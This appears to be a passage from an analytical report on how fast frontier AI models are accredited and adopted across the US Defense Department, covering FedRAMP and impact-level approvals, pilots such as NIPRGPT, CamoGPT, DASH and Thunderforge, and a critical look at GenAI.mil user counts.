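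| 27 Apr 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise, with GPT-5.5 | FedRAMP Moderate | OpenAI |
| 25 June 2026 | GPT-5.4 on Amazon Bedrock | FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 | AWS |
| 31 Aug 2026 (launch) | ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil | IL5 | Department of War |
| 31 Aug 2026 (launch) | Grok for Government on GenAI.mil | IL5 | Department of War |

A personal blog post, *Frontier AI models reach government faster than ever*, tabulates the lag from each model's release to FedRAMP High. The companies' own pages support its dates for GPT-4o (August 2024), Gemini on Vertex AI (March 2025) and the two Claude models (May 2025). Other rows are weaker. The post gives the original GPT-4 a lag of 17 months by using the service's approval in August 2024 as the end date, but Microsoft named only GPT-4o that day. It dates Claude 3.7 Sonnet to July 2025, but AWS's list of approved models, *Amazon Bedrock models*, includes the model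 without a date. It gives no approval date for Gemini 2.0 Flash and treats the model as inheriting one. The post also says that no leading lab holds its own FedRAMP authorization, which has been out of date since OpenAI announced one in April 2026.

### Accreditation, access and accuracy

An accredited service may not offer the newest model. When AWS announced approval of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in May 2025, Anthropic had been selling Claude 3.7 Sonnet for three months. In June 2026 AWS announced approval of GPT-5.4 at IL5, which covers more sensitive data than FedRAMP Moderate, but civilian agencies had been able to use the newer GPT-5.5 at FedRAMP Moderate since April. Model availability can also differ within a single cloud. Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, gained IL5 authorization that June with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and an NVIDIA model, while Claude Opus 4.8 was already available elsewhere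 in GovCloud. Measuring the lag to a service's accreditation would miss these differences.

A model can also run on a government network before it is accredited for general use. In May 2024 William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, told DefenseScoop that the company had put GPT-4 into an isolated Top Secret cloud for the Department of Defense to test. According to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*, the model was not accredited for wider use until January 2025. During those eight months, analysts outside the test could not use it for work. By the time of the approval, Microsoft was promoting GPT-4o instead.

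At the levels it covers, DISA can issue an interim authorization to test, which lets a provider and its customer begin connecting a service before the final decision. AWS's documentation lists the models available in GovCloud separately from those with FedRAMP and IL4/5 approval. Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have been on the first list but not the second in June 2026, since AWS announced it as "available" alongside the newly authorized models but not as one of them. An office that took "available" to mean "authorized" could have put sensitive data into a model not approved for it.

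Accreditation does not guarantee access either. Claude had IL5 approval on Amazon's cloud from May 2025, more than a year before ChatGPT Mil and Grok arrived on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon planned to add Claude to the portal. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the contract dispute with Anthropic ended that plan and that the Pentagon later ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. AWS still had Claude on its FedRAMP list in May 2026, after political leaders had forbidden its use.

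An impact level does not measure accuracy. As eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* pointed out, the identical IL5 clearances of Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok do not show which of them gives better answers. If a logistics officer asks one of them how many pallets a convoy can carry, the clearance means that the officer's question and files will stay protected, but it gives no reason to trust the number. The military checks accuracy separately, through operational testing.

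Companies' announcements can blur the line between accreditation and use. When DISA added Azure OpenAI to its IL5 authorization, Anderson asked readers to picture commanders in the field using AI to analyze operational data in real time, and called such scenarios "realities". By his own account, though, the approval allowed military components to authorize use of the service. It did not require them to, and none had yet shown that the model could do the work he described.

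### Reforms, and new duties from Congress

Since 2025 both FedRAMP and the Pentagon have tried to shorten the accreditation process. FedRAMP's main change is a new route, FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025. Instead of writing long security plans, companies submit machine-readable evidence of how their systems are set up, and much of the checking is automated. They also no longer need a federal agency to sponsor them, a requirement that had kept out firms without a government customer.

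In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced priority accreditation for conversational AI products that could meet the new requirements within two months of qualifying. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product to receive priority, and FedRAMP listed it as planning to finish at the Low level by early November. At the end of December, GSA expected the first three products to finish in January 2026, according to its *AI in action* (2025). The priority process thus took longer than planned, but it was still quicker than the year or more that many cloud services had needed before.

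The 20x route opened to all companies in the summer of 2026, under rules that took effect on 4 July. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets 11 June 2027 as the date when FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications under the old route, Rev5. Military users gain less from 20x than civilians do, because FedRAMP has opened it only at the equivalents of Low and Moderate. As of June 2026, the equivalent of High was still awaiting a pilot. Azure OpenAI, Bedrock and Vertex AI all hold High, but a provider needs DISA's authorization on top of High to reach IL5.

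FedRAMP also now calls an "authorization" a "certification" and has renamed its levels as classes A to D. FedRAMP (2026) matches Class B to the old Low level and Class C to Moderate, and AWS's compliance page listed Class D as "formerly High baseline" in November 2026. A search for "FedRAMP High" will miss approvals made under the new name, and a researcher could mistake the drop in results for a slowdown in approvals.

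In September 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its Risk Management Framework, which it said had relied too much on static checklists and manual work. The new scheme uses automated, continuous monitoring in place of one-time assessments, and two of its ten principles are reciprocity and inheritance. It keeps the authorization decision at the center of the process. The chart in the DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* still has an "Authorize" step, now placed in the phase when a system goes onto the network.

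Hegseth's memo of January 2026 created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not written into law, and it gave the CDAO authority to speed up reciprocity for ATOs. Courtney doubts that the board will be enough, because it deals with blockages one at a time, after they occur. He wants each service to accept the others' approvals of a model by default.

The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which opened on 23 October 2026, lets software companies run their code through the Army's security tests before they bid for a contract, as Mitchell reported. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants a company to get a "green check mark" within minutes. The Army plans to add frontier models to the platform to help sort the weaknesses it finds. If the project works, some of the months of security work will come before the contract, so a lag measured from the contract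 will shrink even if the total work does not. Automated code tests suit a chat interface better than the model behind it, because the model's behavior comes from training, not from code that a scanner can read.

In the defense act for fiscal 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, Congress gave the department 180 days to write a security policy for AI systems, Courtney writes. The policy must cover threats that ordinary cloud reviews were not designed for, including prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document take control of a model, and attacks that tamper with the model or extract it. Another section of the act requires a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI, added to the rules that defense contractors already follow.

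These duties make the 30-day goal harder to meet. The board can waive only requirements that are not set by statute, so it cannot waive the act's own requirements, although it may be able to waive details that the department adds when implementing them. The effect on speed will depend on whether each new model in an approved service has to pass the new checks, or whether the service can pass them once for all its models.

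The act also requires a cross-functional team, to be formed by June 2026, to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance as well as security. If the department makes that framework a condition of approval, a secure model could be rejected for inaccurate answers. Accreditation dates would then be better evidence of a model's fitness for military work, but they would probably come later.

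## Pilots and experiments

Before GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, the Pentagon and the military services ran their own trials of generative AI. Some were two-week software experiments, while one chatbot pilot reached about 700,000 people. A pilot can have full security accreditation, but it remains a pilot until someone promises to keep it running.

### The first chatbots

In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks created Task Force Lima inside the CDAO to work out how the military should use generative AI. It was mainly a study group, so it had no users to count and no model whose deployment could be dated. Over 12 months it analyzed hundreds of tasks and sorted them into 15 areas, from command and control to health care records, according to DefenseScoop.

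Much of the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) concerns moving beyond pilots. Units were finding many uses for the technology, and companies were willing to help, but even the most advanced pilots were short of computing power. The department's network authorization process could not keep up with new security problems, and its purchasing rules suited hardware better than constantly changing software. Testers also had few good methods for evaluating the models.

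The Pentagon closed the task force in December 2024. Its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, took over the same 15 areas and started with $100 million, according to AFCEA, a defense communications association. The task force had also urged the department to speed up the rollout of its own secure chatbots, such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, so that staff would not paste sensitive material into public ones.

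The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT on the unclassified NIPRNet in June 2024, 19 months after ChatGPT came out. Users mostly summarized documents, drafted text and got help with coding. Five months later, Amanda Bullock, the laboratory's AI lead, called it "at its heart, a research experiment" and said she hoped commercial tools would surpass it, according to DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*.

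NIPRGPT launched on open-source models that the laboratory hosted itself, according to the news platform Nordot. The chatbot later reportedly used Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but the Air Force never disclosed which models it used, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how old the models were.

More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried NIPRGPT in its first three months, and about 700,000 people across the department had used it by the end. In July 2025 the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) stated that the tool held an ATO at IL5 and was fit for "operational purposes", but barred users from entering personal or health data. The Army had blocked NIPRGPT from its networks three months earlier, citing cybersecurity and data governance.

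The Air Force shut down NIPRGPT on 31 December 2025, although it had originally planned to do so in 2026. Users had three weeks to switch to GenAI.mil or another approved system, and the Air Force gave them no tool for exporting their work, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. A researcher who measured adoption by NIPRGPT use alone would record a drop to zero that day, even if every user had moved to GenAI.mil.

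The Army's CamoGPT started slightly earlier. According to Comanse (2025), in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*, a team of eight soldiers and contractors at the Army's AI Integration Center ran it. Development began in the fall of 2023, and the first users got it in the spring of 2024. The team hosted open models from Meta, Google and Mistral rather than training its own. Comanse did not give the versions, so the models' age is unknown too. CamoGPT worked on both NIPRNet and the Secret network, SIPRNet, and had 75,000 users by August 2025. Yet Tradewind AI, a marketplace for defense technology, listed it at technology readiness level 4 out of 9, the stage of a laboratory prototype.

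The team hoped to make CamoGPT a program of record, with a lasting place in the Army's budget, but the Army moved it back to research after getting a commercial alternative. DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that CamoGPT had spread "in the absence of an enterprise AI platform solution". The Army still uses it to test AI agents. Some of its data went into EdgeRunner-Camo, a model that runs on computers with no outside connection, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*.

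The commercial alternative was the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which the Army opened in May 2025. It runs on Ask Sage, a platform that offers models from many companies. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025) lists OpenAI's models on Azure, Google Gemini, Mistral, models on Amazon's Bedrock and "LLM3A.3.3", apparently Meta's Llama 3.3. The Army used the workspace to write that announcement. Meta had released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, about five months before the workspace opened.

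Of the early chatbots, Ask Sage came closest to becoming permanent. Its contract had a ceiling of $49 million and a five-year ordering period. A month after the launch, the CDAO added $10 million to extend the workspace beyond the Army, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025). By January 2026, Ask Sage offered more than 23 models, and the Army was keeping it alongside GenAI.mil.

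The Army's launch announcement gave no user count but said staff had updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week, a job that would have taken 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. The ten minutes is an estimate. The announcement also gave no error rate, and the time saved would be smaller if people later had to correct many of the descriptions.

Users could try the workspace free for 30 days. After that, their unit had to get them a token, either from a limited stock the Army had bought or by paying for one. Token purchases would be better evidence of adoption than sign-ups, because a unit has little reason to pay for a tool its people have stopped using.

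The sign-up totals are hard to reconcile with a senior Pentagon official's estimate. In September 2025, The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported Emil Michael's remark that fewer than 50,000 of the Pentagon's three million people used any AI in their jobs. CamoGPT alone had 75,000 users by then. The most likely explanation is that the sign-up totals included everyone who had ever tried a chatbot, while Michael meant regular use. This is consistent with reports that only "thousands" of people used CamoGPT each day.

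### The DASH experiments

User counts do not measure whether a tool improves anyone's work. In 2025 the Air Force tried to measure this in three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). At each two-week event in Las Vegas, software developers worked beside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and built tools for one step in the managers' work. The Air Force then compared results with and without the tools.

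Most of the figures come from three official accounts. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) covers the first experiment, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War) covers the second, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) covers the third.

| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
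|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible and permissible against a target or other object | Match a weapon system to a target | Write a full course of action |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Speed | Crews with tools decided seven times faster than without | Software answered in under 10 seconds and gave 30 times more options than crews alone | Software took under a minute, crews about 19 minutes |
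| Errors | Software on par with people | Software on par with people | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, 48% of the crews' plans |
| Source | Henley | Department of War | Henley |

None of these accounts gives the number of operators, so readers cannot tell how much the results might vary with a different crew.

In DASH 1, the crews first worked through a combat scenario with only their usual tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. This design compares each crew with itself, so differences in skill between crews matter less. But every crew used the software second, so some of the sevenfold gain may come from practice. The second set of scenarios may also have been easier. Having half the crews start with the software would have helped to separate its effect from that of practice.

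DASH 2 produced the largest reported speedup. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, said that the software generated 10 courses of action in about eight seconds, while people generated three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated this as a 400-fold difference per plan. The eight seconds don't include the time someone needs to read the plans and choose one. The sevenfold figure from DASH 1 includes the people's time, so it is a better guide to how much time a commander might save.

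Checking the plans could take up much of the time saved. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour, roughly 300 per problem. A crew that spent one minute on each plan would need five hours to check those for one problem. In practice a crew would look at only a few, so the software would also have to rank the plans well, and the published results do not cover ranking.

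The software's mistakes in DASH 2 were subtle. Claude's example was a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon although the weather was cloudy. According to the official account, the software was as accurate as people, which can be consistent with these mistakes because the crews made mistakes too. The same account included a projection, not tested in the experiment, that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

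DASH 3 was the first DASH experiment in which the Air Force reported that the software made fewer errors than people, but the comparison was skewed in the software's favor. The 97 percent figure is for the best tool, and the Air Force gave no average for all seven teams. The company behind that tool had adjusted spreadsheets and converted written guidance in the briefing material by hand so that its program could read them. The crews had about 20 pages to read and one hour to solve problems that went beyond their usual training, including some in electronic warfare. One crew member was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare.

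Col. John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained most of these limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). He also said the crews used unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew, because clearing new software for the real ones could have taken months. A crew doing a familiar task on its own equipment might well have scored higher than 48 percent.

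The 97 percent figure also does not show that the developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as a closed airfield by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, which are false outputs that a model presents as fact. His speed figures don't quite match, because he described the software as up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods, which would cut 19 minutes to about two, but also said it took less than a minute.

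It is unclear whether any of this software was a frontier model. The Air Force did not identify the companies in DASH 3 or describe how their tools worked. Ohlund warned about language models that don't know military jargon, which suggests that at least some teams used language models. But a conventional search program could have produced DASH 2's thousands of weapon pairings. The experiments are evidence that software can help battle managers, but not that the military had adopted any particular frontier model.

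Ohlund said none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps his team counts in making an executable plan. In May 2026 the Air Force connected three steps in a follow-up called MASH, in which one tool identified objects, another matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and a third wrote courses of action. One captain said his team could now do five or six jobs in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken without the software. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that early trends matched the earlier results but that the analysis was unfinished.

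A Space Force officer led the crew in a further DASH. According to *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), the organizers also used it to test a faster way of buying software, and they reported that Air Force and Space Force staff face similar mental workloads. The Air Force was still running these experiments seventeen months after the first DASH.

### Thunderforge and other planning trials

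Thunderforge is a prototype for headquarters staff planning campaigns, which takes far longer than the minutes a crew had for decisions in DASH. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for working with Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to build it. According to DefenseScoop (2025), Anduril supplies its Lattice software, which combines data from drones and other sensors, and Microsoft supplies large language models. The announcement did not name the models, and the office did not disclose the contract's value.

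Thunderforge's first two customers were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. Defense One (2025) reported that their planners were to use it to develop campaigns, divide resources across a theater and run simulated battles.

Indo-Pacific Command later said it would use Thunderforge's tools in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its staff face a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said that it had already run one exercise and that this was the first time it was using online AI tools to help, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. That makes Thunderforge a pilot at a working headquarters, not only a laboratory project, but it is still not mission use because the enemy and the operation were simulated. No figures on speed and errors comparable to those for DASH seem to be public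 for Thunderforge.

The Army has also tried similar software for battlefield use. In July 2026, the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) described COA-GPT, an experimental planning platform that Army researchers were trying out at Fort Irwin, California. Seven months earlier, another Army article, Heininger's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (2025), had used the line "There are no algorithms in foxholes – yet" to sum up the state of battlefield AI.

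### From a trial to real use

A pilot can show that a use is possible. For example, CamoGPT showed that a team of eight could run language models on the Secret network, which a pilot of an unclassified chatbot could not have shown. With a good comparison group, a pilot can also show that a tool helps, as DASH 1 did to some extent.

A tool that works well for a few hundred testers can become slow or too expensive when a whole service uses it. Five months into NIPRGPT, Bullock said that neither the military's high-performance computers nor its commercial suppliers had enough computing power for it.

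Trials also give users more help than they would get in routine work. At DASH, the developers were on the same floor as the operators and changed the software when the operators complained. A night shift at an operations center would have to work without the developers. A trial in an unclassified simulation cannot show how the software would perform in war, when an enemy may be feeding it false data.

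The Pentagon and its critics disagree about how much testing should come before such trials. In the summer of 2025, shortly after the CDAO signed four prototype agreements with frontier AI companies, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had allowed. She noted that the department had recently halved its operational testing office. She accepted that some research contracts might not need such tests, but said these agreements did because the Pentagon had announced them as a response to critical national security challenges.

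A defense official replied that the department would assess the models' risks and opportunities "as part of" the prototyping and was managing risk throughout. The official declined to answer follow-up questions, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The two sides disagree mainly about what a prototype is. If it is a test, testing the model beforehand would partly duplicate it, but if staff put real data into it or act on its answers, harm can come before the assessment is finished. Khlaaf's example was a model trained further on military data, which outsiders might later extract.

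Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, took a position between the two. He was happy for staff to experiment, but wanted evidence from both company and government tests that the models were reliable before anyone used them in operations. He also asked whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, because the government could do far more with those than with access alone. Anthropic said that it does not share its weights.

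The DASH experiments support parts of both positions. They showed within two weeks that the software could help and that it overlooked clouds. Claude said two weeks was too short to build in all the necessary checks and that a version for real operations would need longer development. The Pentagon's 30-day goal leaves little time for that work unless testing starts before a model's public release, which would require companies to give the military early access.

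## Department-wide rollout and counts of users

On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Earlier chatbots had started in a single service and spread from there, but GenAI.mil appeared on desktops across the department on the same day. Its first tool was Gemini for Government, a version of Google's Gemini for sensitive unclassified work. Staff could chat with it, run longer research tasks and keep their chat histories, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). They could also upload documents, which the tool searched for relevant passages before answering.

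At launch, a pop-up on work computers announced "I want YOU to use AI" and linked to a government website. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites earlier reporting that the rollout was hasty and that some staff had not heard of the project. Joint Base San Antonio reported that posters around the Pentagon and an email from Hegseth then reassured people that the site was genuine. Hegseth also told every member of the department to log in immediately, adding that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day", according to the Air Force Personnel Center. The early user counts therefore partly measure how many people followed an instruction.

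By early February, all but one of the military services had made GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform, and a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the platform had reached 1.1 million unique users.

### Which models staff could open

The Pentagon's announcements use product names, such as Gemini for Government, and the exact model versions do not seem to be public, so the age of the models is uncertain. If staff got Gemini 3 Pro on the first day, the model was 21 days old, since Google released it on 18 November 2025, and the Pentagon met the 30-day goal a month before Hegseth set it. The previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had been generally available since 17 June and would have been almost six months old when GenAI.mil opened.

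The Pentagon announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would be added to GenAI.mil (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). Tucker reported that work on a version for controlled unclassified information began that month. In mid-June, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported an early July launch in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, but OpenAI missed that date by about eight weeks. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government both opened on 31 August, while the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off the platform.

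If ChatGPT Mil ran on GPT-5.5, which civilian agencies could use from April, its model was at least four months old at launch, and if it ran on GPT-5.4, the model was older. OpenAI may instead have switched to a newer model during the six months of preparation.

ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are copies of the chatbot that a user sets up for one kind of task. The Pentagon promised "additional features sequenced over time", according to Vincent. Grok's users could choose automatic, fast or expert mode, but these settings control how the model reasons and do not identify its version.

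News reports have sometimes listed models as available on GenAI.mil before they were. In February, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described ChatGPT as joining Grok and Gemini there, although the Pentagon had only signed an agreement to add Grok. Dating Grok's arrival from that article would put it more than six months too early. In July, Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) listed seven companies' tools as already running on GenAI.mil at IL6 and "IL7". All seven had signed the May agreements for classified networks, which are separate from the platform. In the same article, Stanley, the head of the CDAO, described GenAI.mil's move to higher classification levels as still to come.

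### What officials mean by a user

Organizations count users in several ways. A registered user has an account, whether or not they have ever opened the tool. An ever-active user has opened it at least once, and officials often call these people "unique" users. A weekly user has opened it during a particular week, and a daily user on a particular day. For one tool on one date, daily users cannot outnumber weekly users, and weekly users cannot outnumber ever-active users. The ever-active count never falls, so a captain who tried GenAI.mil in December and never went back is still counted in September.

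The Pentagon's figures mostly count ever-active users, but officials have not always described them that way. On 12 June 2026 Emil Michael told the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). In the press coverage that followed, Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, called these people "daily users", while Hale (2026), in *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can*, wrote only that 1.5 million workers "now use" the platform.

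Hale's wording is almost certainly closer to the truth. On 23 June the CDAO (2026) stated that over 1.6 million people "have used" GenAI.mil since it opened. If 1.5 million people had been using it every day, more than nine in ten of those who had ever tried it would have been daily users, a share that few tools of any kind reach.

The number of prompts also makes 1.5 million daily users implausible. In May Michael's office reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine. GenAI.mil had then been open for about 115 working days, so staff had sent roughly 500,000 prompts on an average working day. That would mean 500,000 daily users if each sent only one prompt, but people usually send several in a sitting, and at five each there would be 100,000. Use had probably grown by June, but it would have had to triple in three weeks for 1.5 million people to send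 even one prompt a day.

Stanley gave the July figure at an Amazon conference in Washington on 30 June. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, was more cautious than Edwards, who reported that the platform "has reached" 1.7 million. MeriTalk reported that the announcement of Grok on 31 August still put the total at just over 1.7 million unique users. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, gave 1.7 million again on 22 September, so either growth had almost stopped over the summer or officials were repeating an old number.

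Mazol also gave the most useful figure for regular use. He estimated that about half a million of the 1.7 million were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day", Harper reported. He began the estimate with "I would say", which suggests an impression more than a measurement. If the estimate is right, use must have risen sharply since the spring, when the total number of prompts would have allowed half a million people only one each per working day and left none for anyone else.

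A day or so after Mazol spoke, Graham reported the Pentagon's top AI officer's figure of more than two million users in one week. If both officials were counting people, this conflicts with Mazol's total of 1.7 million who had ever used the platform. Mazol's total may have been out of date, in which case at least 300,000 people may have joined in the weeks after ChatGPT arrived. Or the weekly figure may count something other than people, so that someone who opened Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok in the same week might appear three times. Until the Pentagon explains the difference, 1.7 million is the safer figure, though it may be out of date.

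The table gives each figure as a share of three million people, the workforce the Pentagon usually cites.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | How the source describes it | Kind of count | Share of 3 million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Feb | 1.1 million | "Unique users" | Ever-active | 37% | DefenseScoop |
| May | 1.3 million | "Users" | Probably ever-active | 43% | CDO Magazine |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | "Using AI every day" | Probably ever-active | 50% | DefenseScoop |
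| 23 June | Over 1.6 million | "Have used" | Ever-active | 53% | CDAO |
| 30 June | Almost 1.7 million | "Users" | Probably ever-active | 57% | Kelley |
| 22 Sept | 1.7 million | "Have used" | Ever-active | 57% | Harper |
| 22 Sept | About 500,000 | "Power users" | Near-daily, estimated | 17% | Harper |
| Late Sept | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Weekly, unexplained | 67% | Graham |

In an office of 30 people that matched the department as a whole, Mazol's figures would mean that 17 had tried the platform, including five who used it nearly every day, and 13 had never opened it. Michael's statement, taken literally, would mean that 15 used it every day. The choice of workforce total has a smaller effect on the result. Michael's 1.5 million is 50 percent of three million people but 43 percent of the 3.5 million he also mentioned.

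### The starting point of 80,000

Officials often contrast these totals with a much smaller one from before the platform opened. Michael said there were just 80,000 AI users in December 2025. The headline of Rogelberg (2026), *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, gives the resulting growth, which is correct if 80,000 and 1.5 million measure the same thing.

Mazol dated the figure of 80,000 users to the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025, and connected it with tools that the Air Force Research Laboratory and others had built in-house. Constantin treated it as the number of people using GenAI.mil at launch. Neither account fits easily with the totals for the earlier chatbots, since NIPRGPT alone had reached far more people. The figure may be an estimate of regular users, or it may be out of date.

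The increase is much smaller when both figures count everyone who had ever used the tool. The total roughly doubled, from 700,000 for NIPRGPT to 1.5 million for GenAI.mil in June. Even this comparison slightly overstates GenAI.mil's gain, because it leaves out people who had used only the Army's chatbots.

Some of the growth also came from people who switched tools, as NIPRGPT's users had to when it closed. In June the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, onto GenAI.mil. Stanley said the move would help bring in new customers. A longtime GAMECHANGER user would become a new GenAI.mil user after logging in to look up the same regulation as before.

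Michael credited the growth to availability, saying that people already used AI at home but "it just wasn't available at work". The early figures partly support him, since the platform gained 1.1 million users in its first eight weeks and only about 100,000 more in the next eleven. But the Pentagon had also put up posters and told everyone to log in. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a senior official in Michael's directorate, described leaders as "cattle-driving" everything onto GenAI.mil. Separating the effect of access from the effect of pressure would require a comparison group that had the tool but was not told to use it.

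### What staff do with it

Most of the work people describe is paperwork. Michael told a Hudson Institute audience that the June figures concerned "the average employee", not warfighters in Central Command. OpenAI listed summarizing policy, drafting and reviewing contract materials, and writing compliance checklists as uses for its tool. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could set up custom versions for repeated tasks such as travel forms. The companies and the Pentagon published these intended uses before or at the launch, so they do not show how often anyone uses the tools this way.

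Staff also have reasons to switch between models. One defense official told Tucker that Gemini was better for searching and pulling information from sources, while ChatGPT was better for "text-based work". That is one person's preference, but it suggests that adding a second or third chatbot may mostly spread existing work across more tools.

Reports to Congress are the most frequent example of time saved. Michael said AI could cut the staff time for one from 200 hours to five. Glassman gave a short-handed team a similar job, and a week later they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. Neither official identified the report. Someone would still need to check the figures in a five-hour draft, and Michael did not say whether the five hours included that.

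Even if the saving is real and general, it is small for a department of this size. Rogelberg cites GAO data showing that Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, the total would be 273,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 130 full-time staff. The department would need similar savings on many other routine tasks to make a visible difference to a workforce of three million.

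Users also build agents on the platform, which are versions of a model customized for a particular task. In April Glassman said staff had made 100,000 of them in about two weeks, or one for every 12 people who had ever used GenAI.mil. Later counts conflict. On 23 June the CDAO reported "hundreds of thousands" of agents, but a week later Stanley said more than 100,000. One count may include every agent staff ever created, and the other only the custom agents still on the platform. There seems to be no public figure for how many agents people used more than once, which would separate working tools from abandoned experiments.

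### Shortages of training and computing power

Before GenAI.mil, Michael said, staff did not know where to find AI tools or what the rules allowed. The department offered free training to all staff at the launch, but by June 50,000 people had signed up and there was still a waiting list. That is about 3 percent of the people who had used the platform by then. Many of the others may have already known how to ask a chatbot for a job description from doing so at home, but they may still have needed to learn how to catch the model's mistakes.

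Computing power is a more serious limit. In September Stanley said he was scared by the spread of AI into every product, because "we don't have the capacity". He wanted the department to reduce running costs by matching the size of each model to its task. That makes sense for travel forms, which do not need the most capable model, but it conflicts with Hegseth's demand for the newest models. If GenAI.mil sends routine questions to smaller, cheaper models, millions of people could use the platform while rarely using a frontier model.

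Michael raised the same problem in June. The Pentagon had asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and other computing infrastructure. He said the Pentagon could not rely on ordinary commercial clouds for Secret and Top Secret work. Expanding GenAI.mil to the classified networks would therefore mean competing for scarcer computers than those that run the unclassified site.

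### Outside checks on the counts

No survey of GenAI.mil's users or audit of its figures seems to be public, so nearly everything known about its use comes from the officials who promote it. Rogelberg asked the department to comment on its claims and got no reply. The outside evidence she gathered is mostly about other workplaces. Researchers at the Brookings Institution interviewed technologists at eight federal agencies and found that the data on AI use in the federal workforce was inconsistent. They blamed slow adoption on staff shortages, a cautious culture, purchasing and funding problems, and low public trust. Their study ended in 2025, just as GenAI.mil opened, so it describes the conditions the platform was meant to overcome.

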